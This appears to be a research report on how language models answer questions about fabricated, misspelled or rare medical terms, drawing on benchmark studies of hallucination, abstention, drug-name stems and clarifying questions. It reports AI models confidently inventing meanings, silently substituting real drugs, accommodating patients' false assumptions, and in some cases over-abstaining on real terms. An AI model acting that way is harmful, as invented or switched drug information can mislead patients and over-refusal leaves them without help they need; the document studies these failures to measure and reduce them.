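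Presupposition can't be the whole explanation. Asking when a term originated also presupposes that it exists, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 hallucinated less often when asked for a date than when asked whether the term exists. Jung and Gonen suggest that a date or a place is a narrow kind of answer, whereas many different sentences could pass as a meaning. In support of this, models invented answers more often when asked about a term's etymology, uses and related concepts, which also allow many answers, than when asked about dates and places.

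The way replies are counted may also lower the hallucination rates for dates. A reply that a term "has no specific date of origin" treats the term as real, but it can count as an abstention because it gives no date. The gap between existence and meaning does not always appear. On named entities, Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated in 29.33% of answers about existence and 28.59% of answers about meaning.

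### Familiar parts, medical training and model size

Models invented meanings more often for medical terms built from recognisable words than for wholly unfamiliar ones. Jung and Gonen used a list of disease names to create combinations such as "myelopathy carcinomas", and another list that includes drugs and diseases to create new words such as "Airsicol" and "Clutterine". The table shows how often the six models that completed the whole set explained these terms when asked for a meaning.

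| Model | Recombined disease names | New words such as "Airsicol" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 17.90% | 5.63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.88% | 4.97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.19% | 7.62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.56% | 17.22% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.37% | 24.17% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.90% | 73.18% |

This fits what Ferrando and colleagues found about the internal features for known names, since both words in "myelopathy carcinomas" are familiar and might weaken the model's tendency to decline. It is also easier to make up a meaning from two real words than from "Clutterine". The experiment can't separate these explanations, but under either one, a fabricated term made of ordinary medical words is probably a harder test than a strange-looking name.

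Jung and Gonen tested two medical models and the general models they derive from on 1,102 fabricated medical terms, and only one medical model did better than its general counterpart. Averaged over the four kinds of question, MedGemma 4B failed to abstain 47.22% of the time, about half the rate of Gemma 3 4B (90.13%). BioMistral 7B failed more often than the original Mistral 7B, at 76.02% against 66.79%. The developers trained the two medical models differently, so the comparison does not show which part of the training helped or did harm.

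Larger models were not consistently safer either. Among the Qwen 3 models, rates mostly fell as size rose from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, but on the meaning question the rate rose from 8.02% at 14 billion to 13.68% at 32 billion. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model explained 50.94% of the fabricated terms, compared with 26.42% for the 8-billion-parameter version. In Jia and colleagues' tests, larger Llama models were usually better at expanding real abbreviations. A model that is better at finding plausible meanings for real terms may also be more likely to invent meanings for terms that have none.

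Models that write out their reasoning before answering generally invented more, except on the existence question. GPT-OSS 20B invented meanings for fewer terms at medium reasoning effort (41.01%) than at low effort (54.77%), but these rates cover only completed answers. At medium effort it often ran out of space, completing about 80% of its answers about meaning and only a quarter of those about place.

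### What counts as abstaining

Jung and Gonen define abstention more broadly than this report does. They sort abstentions into five kinds, four of which correspond to responses in the zoravastatin example.

| Their label | What the model does | Closest response in the zoravastatin example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | States that it does not know the term or cannot confirm it | Abstention |
| Alternative | Suggests that the user meant a different term and explains that one | Stated correction |
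| Context | Asks where the term comes from | Clarifying question |
| Decompose | Breaks the term into parts to make a guess | Labelled guess |
| Presume | Avoids the question but treats the term as real | None |

A model could therefore have a low hallucination rate without ever stating that a term is unfamiliar, if it responded each time with a real disease that has a similar name. That could be the best response to a misspelling, but when the term refers to nothing, the patient gets information about a disease they did not ask about.

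Abstentions can also contain invented claims. Jung and Gonen found specific factual claims about related concepts in 35.9% of the 64 abstentions they read. They checked these claims on the web and found something false in just under half of those answers, or 17.2% of all 64. For example, Qwen 3 8B rightly replied that the "Delta Air train crash" did not appear to be a recognised event, but then described a train derailment that had grounded a Delta plane in 2017, which the researchers highlight as hallucinated.

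Suppose a model hallucinates in 35% of its answers and abstains in the other 65%, and that 17.2% of those abstentions contain a false claim. The abstentions would add about 11 percentage points (0.65 × 17.2%), so about 46% of all its answers would contain an invention. This is only a rough illustration, because the 64 answers came from several models. A patient who reads an honest "I don't recognise this term" has little reason to distrust a false claim in the next sentence.

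### How citation errors inflate the total

A false treatment protocol can do more harm than a false journal reference, because it could change what happens to a patient, while the reference wastes a clinician's time. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) separated these kinds of error in an audit of answers about orthodontics, the straightening of teeth and jaws. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B answered the same 100 questions in May and June 2026, without web search. Forty-five of the questions contained a fabricated element. In 20 of them it was the subject of the question, and in the other 25 it was a detail in an otherwise realistic question, such as a made-up bracket system listed among real systems.

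Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination by the researchers' broad definition, but only 65 (13.0%) were "clinically consequential", meaning they could alter a treatment decision. Nearly all of the 65 described a treatment protocol or clinical concept that does not exist, and a few gave a wrong number.

Most of the difference comes from citations. The broad definition counts an answer as hallucinated if the checking program failed to verify even one reference. In 78 answers, the only fault was a reference that could not be checked because the database request failed, which is not the model's error. Excluding these answers lowers the total to 371 (74.2%).

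A model that cites more references also has more chances to fail. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0 references per answer, and the databases had no record of 15.8% of them. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 per answer, with no record of 48.9%. If each reference fails independently, the chance that an answer contains at least one bad reference is

1 − (1 − error rate)^(number of references)

If each reference independently has a 15.8% chance of being wrong, an answer with three references has a 40% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.842³), and an answer with 11 has an 85% chance. A model could therefore more than double its hallucination rate by citing more references, even if they were just as accurate and its medical advice did not change.

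By the broad definition, the models' rates ranged from 73% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 100% (Llama 3.3). For clinically consequential answers, the rates ranged only from 10% to 16%. No two models differed significantly on these answers after correction for multiple comparisons, and the choice of question mattered far more than the choice of model.

| Type of question | Answers | Clinically consequential |
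|---|---|---|
| No fabricated element | 275 | 5 (1.8%) |
| Fabricated detail within a realistic question | 125 | 31 (24.8%) |
| Fabricated element as the subject | 100 | 29 (29.0%) |

The models accepted fabricated details mentioned in passing about as often as they accepted a fabricated subject. This is relevant to presupposition because a model has less opportunity to object to a detail when the question is about something else.

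The contrast with ordinary questions is partly a product of the scoring. An answer could count as describing a fabricated protocol only if the question contained a fabricated element, so a protocol invented in reply to an ordinary question would not have counted. The scoring also affected the difference between the rates for fabricated measurements and biomechanical concepts (70%) and for fabricated cases and studies (0%), because the researchers had decided in advance that only some types of fabrication could be clinically consequential. They put made-up appliances in a separate category for errors that mainly waste time and money. Including these would have raised the clinical total from 65 answers to 124 (24.8%).

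The scoring program also relied on wording. It counted an answer about a fabricated protocol if the answer had at least 500 characters and matched none of 36 patterns that express uncertainty. The program might therefore have missed a detailed invention because it contained a single "may", though when the researchers ignored such hedges, the share of clinically consequential answers rose only to 14.4%. No clinician outside the research team rated the danger of the individual answers.

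### Results for newer models

The published results on fabricated medical terms come from models well behind the current best. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the orthodontic audit, is several releases old. A search in early October 2026 found no such results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.

The nearest substitute is *BullshitBench*, a test of nonsense questions. Its second version has 100 questions, 15 of them medical, written using 13 techniques, such as naming a plausible framework that doesn't exist. Three models grade each answer as clear pushback, partial challenge or acceptance of the nonsense. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models accepted the nonsense at least half the time, regardless of developer. Towards the end of that year, new Claude models began to push back more than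 70% of the time.

Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, interprets the lead of the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models as a sign that developers can train this ability, and that it does not simply come with size or longer reasoning. This is consistent with Jung and Gonen's results, in which size had an uneven effect. One of the three graders is a Claude model and may favour other Claude models, though the other two come from OpenAI and Google.

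The scores cover all subjects together, and the search found no separate medical score. A medical score would be coarse, because each of the 15 medical questions would count for almost 7 percentage points. A nonsense question can also consist entirely of real terms, so a model that rejects an absurd method might still explain Helkand disease as if it were real.

Newer models have also accepted false premises that do not involve terms. Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, reports that Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini fabricated diagnoses in 18% of cases where the researchers had left out the supporting images.

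### The same answers under different counting rules

A rate of 65% in one study and 35% in another does not mean that one model invents nearly twice as often, because the studies don't count the same things. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about made-up drugs as follows:

- 40 answers describe the drug as if it were real
- 10 describe a real drug with a similar name, without mentioning the change
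- 10 describe a real drug and tell the user about the change
- 10 offer a labelled guess
- 30 decline, but 5 of these add a false claim about a related drug

| Answers counted as hallucinations | Rate |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the made-up drug | 40% |
| The same, plus silent corrections | 50% |
| The same, plus refusals that contain a false claim | 55% |
| Everything except a refusal without false claims | 75% |

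Jung and Gonen's rule would give 40% or 50%, depending on how the judge classifies silent corrections. They count a stated correction as an abstention, but their instructions to the judge do not mention silent ones. The judge could treat a silent correction as an answer to a "revised question", which counts as abstaining, or as information about the made-up term, which does not.

Omar and colleagues' definition, elaborating on the fabricated detail, also needs interpretation when the detail resembles something real. Neurostatin, for example, is the name of a fatty molecule that slows the growth of certain brain cells. A model that mentioned this molecule in reply to "serum neurostatin" would be partly right, but would still be wrong to treat the blood test as established.

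An answer can also reject a false assumption and then proceed as if it were true. *MedRedFlag* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, therefore separately scores whether an answer addresses a false assumption and whether it accommodates the assumption by providing the information requested. The first score depends on how many false assumptions an answer must address. The 100 test questions contain 169 of them, and the main result gives credit for addressing any one in a question.

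A model can use a made-up term without inventing a meaning for it if the prompt supplies information about the term. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) replaces the names of treatments with nonsense words such as "blirbex", both in a question and in the medical evidence supplied with it. A model can report the evidence about blirbex, although it might still do well to mention that it doesn't otherwise know the name.

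### From test rates to patients' questions

None of these rates is an estimate of how often patients receive invented information. The researchers chose how many fabricated terms to include, and that choice largely determines the total. In the orthodontic audit, 26.7% of answers to questions with a fabricated element were clinically consequential, compared with 1.8% of the others. With 45 fabricated questions in 100, the overall rate is

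0.45 × 26.7% + 0.55 × 1.8% = 13.0%

If only one question in 100 contained a fabricated element, it would be

0.01 × 26.7% + 0.99 × 1.8% = 2.0%

Nobody seems to have measured how often patients ask about medical terms that don't exist, but it must be much less often than they make typing errors. Out of 10,000 questions, about 1,400 would contain a typo, based on the 14% estimate that Joshi cites for health searches. If 10 contained a nonexistent term, a model that invents a meaning 65% of the time would do so for six or seven patients. If it misread only 1% of the questions with typos, it would give 14 patients an answer about the wrong thing.

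Fabricated terms are still useful as stand-ins for rare real ones, which patients ask about. Jung and Gonen compared how often eight models abstained on fabricated concepts and on real concepts with no more than 15 matches in the web collection. Across 64 combinations of model, concept type and question type, the two abstention rates had a correlation of 0.755, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The correlation between the rates for fabricated and common concepts was only 0.322. A model that readily explains "hemophilia lymphoma" is therefore also likely to answer readily about a rare real disease, and may get it wrong.

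Models that often decline to answer on fabricated terms also tend to decline on rare real ones. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B had the lowest hallucination rates of the six models that completed the whole set, but they also tended to abstain more often on common concepts. Some of their apparent skill at spotting fabricated terms may come from a general tendency to decline, which leads to over-abstention on common terms.

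*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) used general rather than medical questions to test a model that runs on the user's own device. The model declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions but invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise.

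## Guessing a meaning from the parts of a word

Doctors built much of their vocabulary from Greek and Latin roots, so medical words contain a lot of information about their own meaning. In "cholecystectomy", "chole" means bile, "cyst" means a sac and "ectomy" means cutting out, so someone who has never seen the word can work out that it means removing the gallbladder. A model that has processed thousands of words with these parts can often do the same, but it ignores this information if it declines every unfamiliar term.

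The parts of a word can also mislead. The ending "-oma" usually means a tumour, as in melanoma, but a haematoma is a collection of blood and glaucoma is an eye disease. Both words in "mycosis fungoides" refer to fungi, so a patient might buy an antifungal cream for it, but the disease is a lymphoma (a cancer of white blood cells) that appears in the skin.

### What a drug's ending can support

Drug names follow stricter rules. The World Health Organization (WHO) selects an international generic name for each new active ingredient, and the names of related drugs share a "stem", usually at the end. According to WHO's *Health products policy and standards*, the stem lets doctors and pharmacists recognise a group of drugs with similar activity. For example, -olol marks beta-blockers such as bisoprolol, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, and -gliflozin marks drugs that make the kidneys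 pass more sugar into the urine.

American regulators approved bexagliflozin, which lowers blood sugar in type 2 diabetes, in January 2023. A model trained on text from before then may have very little information about the drug, but it can correctly guess what the drug does from the ending "-gliflozin", which other drugs with the same effect share.

The ending -gliflozin doesn't indicate a drug's dose. People take 20 mg of bexagliflozin a day, but 5 or 10 mg of dapagliflozin and 100 or 300 mg of canagliflozin. A model that guessed the dose of bexagliflozin from one of the other two could give a figure four times too low or fifteen times too high. Drugs with the same ending can also have different purposes. American regulators approved sotagliflozin in 2023 to reduce the complications of heart failure, not to lower blood sugar.

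Interactions can also differ between drugs with the same stem. Grapefruit juice can raise the amount of simvastatin in the blood to a dangerous level but hardly affects rosuvastatin, another statin. A proper stem doesn't show that a drug is on the market either, because WHO names many substances while companies are still testing them. WHO's *INN Recommended List 91* (2024) states that listing a name does not imply any recommendation to use the substance. Anyone can also put a real ending on an invented name, as in zoravastatin.

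### Endings that mislead

Some generic names contain a stem by accident or for historical reasons. Stanozolol ends in -olol but is an anabolic steroid, a type of drug that builds muscle. For each stem, a WHO guide (2017) also lists the names that contain the stem but don't fit its definition.

Brand names don't follow the system. *International Nonproprietary Names (INNs)* lists -ac as the stem for a group of anti-inflammatory drugs that includes diclofenac. Prozac also ends in -ac, but it is a brand of the antidepressant fluoxetine. The stems also change. WHO's *INN 79th Executive Summary* (2024) reports four new stems or substems from a single meeting, so a model can lack information about the ending as well as the drug.

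In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a model misled by a real drug name. They asked OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, whether antazoline is effective for allergic conjunctivitis, an eye inflammation that hay fever often causes. Antazoline is an antihistamine used in eye drops for this condition, but the best-known drugs ending in -azoline, such as the nasal spray oxymetazoline, narrow blood vessels. The model described antazoline as a drug that narrows blood vessels, said it does not treat the underlying allergy, and warned of raised blood pressure. Mo and colleagues traced the false description to naphazoline, which does narrow blood vessels.

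The same model made a different kind of mistake about seliciclib, an experimental drug. The ending -ciclib indicates a drug that blocks a family of enzymes involved in cell division, and the model got this class right. But it attributed to seliciclib the targets and trial results of related breast cancer drugs.

### Made-up drugs with real endings

Mo and colleagues tested how much a drug name's ending alone can influence a model's answers, using about 650 drug-name parts from an American Medical Association list. For each part, they compared a real drug, such as ampicillin, with a made-up name that kept the real ending ("dimicillin") and an entirely made-up name ("dimiglimto"). Ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, chose a definition from four options, including "non-existent drug", and answered questions about whether the drug worked for a particular condition.

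The models accepted names like dimicillin more readily than names like dimiglimto, and many also accepted "tablecillin", which adds "-cillin" to the word "table". In the multiple-choice test, larger models tended to choose the definition suggested by the ending more often than small ones did. The antibiotic definition is a plausible guess for dimicillin, but the models had no option to indicate that they were guessing.

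Prompting the models to reason before answering made them reject more of the made-up drug names and slightly more of the real ones. Jung and Gonen, however, found that models trained to reason generally invented more. The two studies used different models and methods, so the effect of reasoning is unclear.

Mo and colleagues checked 70 answers that treated a made-up drug as real and found that 55 contained facts about real drugs. Often the model presented the made-up name as another name for a real medicine. This resembles silent correction, but the user has even less reason to suspect a switch because they still see the name they typed. In 33 of the 55 answers, the model mixed the borrowed facts with fabricated ones.

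Mo and colleagues also estimated how much a model relies on the ending when the drug is real. They compared the probabilities (P) that the model gives to the correct definition:

ending's share = [P(made-up start, real ending) − P(all made up)] / [P(real name) − P(all made up)]

Suppose a model gives the correct definition a probability of 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.7 for dimicillin and 0.1 for dimiglimto. The ending then accounts for 0.6 of the 0.8 difference between ampicillin and dimiglimto, or 75%. Mo and colleagues averaged this share over ten made-up versions of each name and compared it with the contributions of the start of the name and the whole name. The ending contributed most to Qwen 2.5 7B's choices for 206 of 653 real drugs, and the whole name contributed most for 157. For another 250, the model did not reliably distinguish the real name from nonsense.

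The whole name mattered more when the question was about treating a condition. In the multiple-choice test, OLMo relied somewhat more on the ending for drugs that appeared less often in its training text. A correct answer about such a drug may therefore be a guess from the ending of its name, although these results come from models far smaller than the current best.

### An exam about an organ that does not exist

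A model can also correctly answer questions about terms with no established meaning by using the text around them. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* with a fictional organ, the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the account into a textbook of about 35,000 words. From these textbooks, the models wrote 488 four-option questions in total and translated them into French.

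Fourteen models took the test without seeing the textbooks. Twelve were general models from 2023 and 2024, and two had extra medical training. Two physicians, also without the textbooks, answered a sample of 100 English questions.

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% |
| Each of the two physicians | 27% |
| Average of the 14 models | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, in a separate test | 70.1% |
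| DeepSeek-V3, shown only the options | 46.5% |

GPT-4o did best of the 14 models, scoring 69% to 74% depending on the language and which model wrote the questions. In English, the two medical models beat the general model they were built on, but they didn't do so consistently in French.

The models could not have learned about the Glianorex, so their scores came from clues in the questions, general medical knowledge and exam habits. DeepSeek-V3 kept almost half of its advantage over random choice even without seeing the question. When the question is included, it can provide further clues. One published example describes a man who works night shifts, gets little exercise, eats poorly and drinks. The correct option recommends a supplement, exercise, giving up alcohol and a more regular body clock, along with tests and stress management. A reader can match these to his habits without knowing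 what the organ does.

Language models wrote the questions, and the wording of the correct answers may contain patterns that other models can detect. GPT-4 Turbo scored 65% on its own English questions and 69% on Claude's, which is some evidence that models don't simply do better on their own wording. But models from different developers may share the same patterns. The comparison group was only two physicians, who reported that they resorted to guessing because so many questions depended on recalling fictional terms. The result is strong evidence that a high multiple-choice score need not reflect knowledge of the subject, but weaker evidence that models are better than doctors at informed guessing.

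Griot and colleagues also read some of DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. In one case, the model labelled its answer as a guess, writing that the disease and the test were fictional and that it had to infer the answer from context and general medical principles. In another case on the same exam, it confabulated a meaning, writing that "Glianorex Imagery Sonography" was the most specific test for the disease because it shows inflammation directly.

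### Where a guess becomes an invention

A guess about an unfamiliar term is useful only if the term or its context supports it. The ending -gliflozin, for example, supports a guess that a drug affects blood sugar. Nothing in the name "Helkand disease" suggests genes or the bowel, so a model that calls it "probably a genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea" is inventing a meaning, even though it hedges.

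The answer also has to show that support so the user can check it. If OLMo had replied that antazoline shares its ending with several drugs that narrow blood vessels, it would still have been wrong. But a pharmacist could have seen the mistake at once, because antihistamines can have that ending too. Models rarely show their support. Mo and colleagues gave each of three small models 70 made-up names with real endings and asked it to choose a definition for each name and explain the choice.

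| Model | Chose the definition that fits the ending | Of these, mentioned the ending |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 26 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41 | 8 |
| Meditron3 7B (medical) | 42 | 2 |

The ending was the only real clue in these names, but 87 of the 109 explanations left it out. When an explanation does mention the ending, a patient can look up whether -gliflozin is a stem for diabetes drugs, even though the model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. Whether it was matters much more to researchers who study the model than to the patient.

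Finally, the answer has to say that the meaning is uncertain and include only what the evidence supports. A good answer about bexagliflozin might be, "I don't know this drug. Its ending suggests a diabetes medicine that works through the kidneys, but I am guessing from the name, so follow the dose on the label." If the model added "the usual dose is 10 mg", that would be a confabulation. Jung and Gonen count an answer that breaks a term into parts as an abstention, which is reasonable only if the answer doesn't add such details.

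### Whether readers notice the label

A label such as "likely" doesn't help readers who skip it and remember only "diabetes medicine". The evidence on whether readers do this is indirect. Earlier studies cited in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that people broadly agree on the probabilities such words convey, so a reader who notices one will probably understand it much as others do.

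Hedging generally makes a writer seem less credible, but medicine may be an exception. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) cites a study in which readers rated descriptions of medical research as more trustworthy when they contained hedges. No published study appears to have directly tested how patients respond to a labelled guess about an unfamiliar drug.

A more serious problem is that models hedge in the wrong places. Mo and colleagues counted how many of the answers that treated a name as a real drug expressed any uncertainty about it.

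| Model | Made-up name, real ending | Name made up throughout | Real drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.8% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 27.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |
| Meditron3 7B | 33.6% | 29.0% | 41.9% |

Gemini almost never hedged. OLMo hedged about as often on real drugs as on made-up names with real endings, and Meditron3 hedged more often on the real drugs. A patient who trusted the unhedged answers would gain little protection from OLMo's hedges and might be worse off with Meditron3's. However, the count included any "may" or "might" about the drug, and these words are common in sound medical advice. The figures don't show how often a model made the more specific statement that it was guessing from the name's ending.

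## When to correct, ask, guess or decline

A label such as "I am guessing" takes a second to read. A clarifying question delays the answer until the patient replies, and the patient may have to find the medicine box first. Whether to ask depends on how likely the model is to have misread the term and how much harm a misreading would do.

### A rule for when to ask

A simple rule captures this trade-off. A model should act on a reading without checking only if

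(1 − p) × L < C

Here p is the probability that the reading is right, L is the loss if it is wrong, and C is the loss from asking. The left side is the average loss from not checking. If we set C at 1, L is the number of unnecessary questions that would be as bad as one wrong answer.

Suppose L is 200 (all the numbers in these examples are invented). The chance of error must then be below 1 in 200, so p must be above 0.995. If the model is only 50% confident in its reading of a drug name, the average loss from guessing is 0.5 × 200 = 100, compared with 1 for asking. If it reads "diabtes" as "diabetes" with 99.99% confidence, the average loss is 0.0001 × 200 = 0.02, and a question would waste the patient's time. The threshold is lower when less is at stake. For the name of a moisturiser, L might be 4, and confidence above 75% would be enough.

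The probability p must allow for the chance that the term is unknown, unlike the 91% for Celebrex in the question about malaria tablets.

The loss L depends on what the answer contains. Someone who asks whether they can suddenly stop taking "klonodine" should be told not to stop without medical advice, whether they take clonidine or Klonopin. A model can give that advice at once, then ask which drug it is before describing the warning signs. For the same reason, a labelled guess at what bexagliflozin treats is safer than a guess at its dose.

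### Why stating a correction lowers the loss

Stating a correction lets the user object, though it doesn't make the reading more likely to be right. Suppose that patients notice nine in ten wrong names when the model mentions the change, and that an error they notice does no harm. L then falls from 200 to 20, and the threshold falls from 0.995 to 0.95.

The table compares four responses at three levels of confidence. Stating a correction adds a penalty of 0.1 for the extra reading, and abstaining has a penalty of 5 because the patient has to phone a pharmacist.

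| Response | "diabtes", 99.99% | Drug name, 97% | Drug name, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent correction | 0.02 | 6 | 100 |
| Stated correction | 0.10 | 0.7 | 10.1 |
| Clarifying question | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Abstention | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Silent correction is best for "diabtes", a stated correction is best for the fairly clear drug name, and a question is best for the doubtful one. The row for questions applies only if the patient can answer. If they can't, declining to answer becomes the best response to the doubtful name.

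The least certain of these numbers is the share of wrong names that patients notice, nine in ten. Even the developer of the Bangladeshi prescription app confirmed a wrong name when testing it. If patients noticed only half of the wrong names, a stated correction at 97% confidence would carry a penalty of 3.1, and asking would be better.

### Calling the prescriber and reading back

Pharmacists and nurses have long had similar habits. A pharmacist who can't tell which of two drugs a prescription names should phone the prescriber instead of dispensing the likelier one. A nurse who takes an order by phone writes it down, reads it back and waits for the prescriber to confirm it. Staff may also spell out the drug's name and say numbers digit by digit, so that nobody hears "fifteen" as "fifty".

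Reading an order back resembles a stated correction, but the nurse does it even when she has no doubts. This matters when she is sure she heard hydroxyzine but the doctor ordered hydralazine, because she would put p close to 1 and under the formula she would not check. A model that confidently misreads a name has the same problem.

A chatbot can repeat the drug's name and purpose at the start of its answer: "Hydralazine, the blood-pressure drug, can cause headaches." A patient who takes hydroxyzine for itching might miss the wrong name but would probably notice the wrong purpose.

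The comparison fails when a patient pastes in a line from a discharge letter, because they may be no better than the model at interpreting the abbreviations.

### What developers want their models to do

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, lists misunderstanding the task as a risk. To reduce it, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". The document places incorrect medication doses under a separate risk, that the model understands the task but makes errors in carrying it out. The remedies for those errors include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves.

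An unfamiliar drug name can make a misunderstanding look like a factual error. If a patient takes Cerebyx and the model gives the correct dose of Celebrex, the patient sees a wrong dose because the model misunderstood which drug the patient meant. A model that checked only its facts about Celebrex would find nothing to correct.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a guideline headed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to a list in the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A model states an assumption when it tells the user how it has corrected a term. However, guidelines are the weakest kind of instruction in OpenAI's scheme, and context alone can override them. For example, a developer who asks for one-line answers in a pharmacy app might override this guideline unintentionally.

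OpenAI revised the document again on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revision clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which would cover a question about a drug that doesn't exist. It also adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its Claude models to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", and acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant. For potentially harmful requests, it wants Claude to weigh factors including the probability of harm, its severity and whether it is reversible. The first two correspond to 1 − p and L.

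Anthropic also warns against too much caution. It doesn't regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, and it lists poor answers to medical questions "out of excessive caution" as a fault. It also lists asking more clarifying questions than necessary, but only for simple tasks that Claude carries out for a user, such as editing files, where a mistake may be easy to undo.

"As appropriate" and "genuine ambiguity" leave the threshold to the model's judgement, so it is unclear whether 97% confidence in a drug name is enough. The documents also describe aims, not measured behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, not a claim that the company's models already follow it perfectly.

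### Whether models ask when they should

Doctors use the term "premature closure" for settling on a diagnosis before they have enough information. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models for the same fault between November 2025 and April 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1.

The study's main source was HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. It used all 181 questions that physicians had tagged as low-risk but lacking context, and all 180 that lacked context and might be urgent. It also included 250 questions with enough context to answer and 250 that called for hedging or a follow-up question.

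When the low-risk questions lacked context, the models answered without asking for clarification 73% (GPT-5.4) to 96% (DeepSeek R1) of the time. On the urgent ones, the failure rate was only 5% to 36%. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger but overlook missing information when a question seems harmless. This is worrying for drug names, because a question about when to take a tablet seems harmless even if the model has misidentified the drug.

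The two rates measure different things, though. A model failed a low-risk question if it didn't ask for more information, but it failed an urgent one if it didn't direct the patient to appropriate care, so it could pass every urgent question without asking anything. The standard prompt also asked for a "clear, direct" response, which may have discouraged questions. GPT-5.4, which had the lowest rate on the low-risk questions, was also the judge for the main results, although its judgments largely matched those of a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7.

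The models showed little sign of asking questions too often. When a question contained enough context, they asked for clarification or directed the patient to care in only 3.5% of answers on average. That figure did not change when the researchers added a safety prompt telling the models to recommend immediate care for possible emergencies and to express uncertainty instead of speculating.

The safety prompt reduced premature closure across all 861 questions by 4 to 8 percentage points. It didn't tell the models to ask questions, and some of the improvement came from other changes in their answers. When a patient described recurring hand tremors, Grok 3 at first gave a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice. With the safety prompt, it mentioned causes briefly and put more emphasis on seeing a clinician. Its score rose from 0.08 to 0.75 out of 1.

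In another experiment, Handler and colleagues took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of exam-style questions, and removed the correct option from half of them. The models could abstain, but they chose a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time. This experiment is closer to the problem of an unknown term, because when a drug is new, the right answer is also missing from the options the model knows.

| Model | Chose a wrong option, standard prompt | Chose a wrong option, safety prompt |
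|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

The safety prompt in this experiment told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident. Grok 3 improved most, but it answered fewer of the intact questions correctly. The other four models lost an average of only one point of accuracy on intact questions from MedQA and a similar African test. The ranking also depends on the task. Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst in this experiment but the best on 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers, although it still failed 59% of those.

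The options in the prompt can affect a model's confidence as well as its choice. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), whose tests include medical questions with crucial context removed, found that most models became more uncertain when given an explicit option to abstain. An estimate of p may therefore depend on whether the prompt allows the model to decline.

None of these experiments used misspelled or fabricated terms. A model might ask more readily about a strange word, which is visible in the text, than about a symptom the patient forgot to mention. Or it might ask less readily, if it reads the strange word as a familiar one.

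### When the words are clear but the assumption is wrong

Patients also ask questions that use familiar words but rest on a mistake. For example, someone finds a small lump under their arm and asks for the best treatment for lymphoma, though no one has diagnosed it. The model can explain lymphoma, and that information helps it detect the mistake. When a term is unknown, the model lacks that information and can't determine whether the patient has made a mistake.

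*MedRedFlag* contains 1,103 patient questions that rest on mistaken assumptions, taken from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians reply. The researchers used GPT-5 to search 33,090 exchanges for what they call redirection, where the clinician answers a different question from the one the patient asked. Doctors redirect when a direct answer would be harmful or impossible, for example because the patient hasn't realised that the problem is urgent.

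The researchers tested five models on 100 of the questions and scored separately whether each answer addressed a false assumption and whether it accommodated one. In a further test, they gave the models a list of the false assumptions in each question.

| Model | Addressed | Accommodated | Accommodated when given the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
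| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |

GPT-5's two rates add up to 161%, so at least 61% of its answers must have done both. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red, injured toe and asks how to remove a splinter. She needs to see a doctor immediately, because infections in a diabetic foot can spread quickly. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, then began a step-by-step guide to dealing with it.

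Even when given the list of mistakes, GPT-5 accommodated them in 60% of its answers. Giving the models relevant medical texts also made them accommodate mistakes less often, but it made all five less likely to correct them. The researchers suggest that training equates helpfulness with answering the question as asked.

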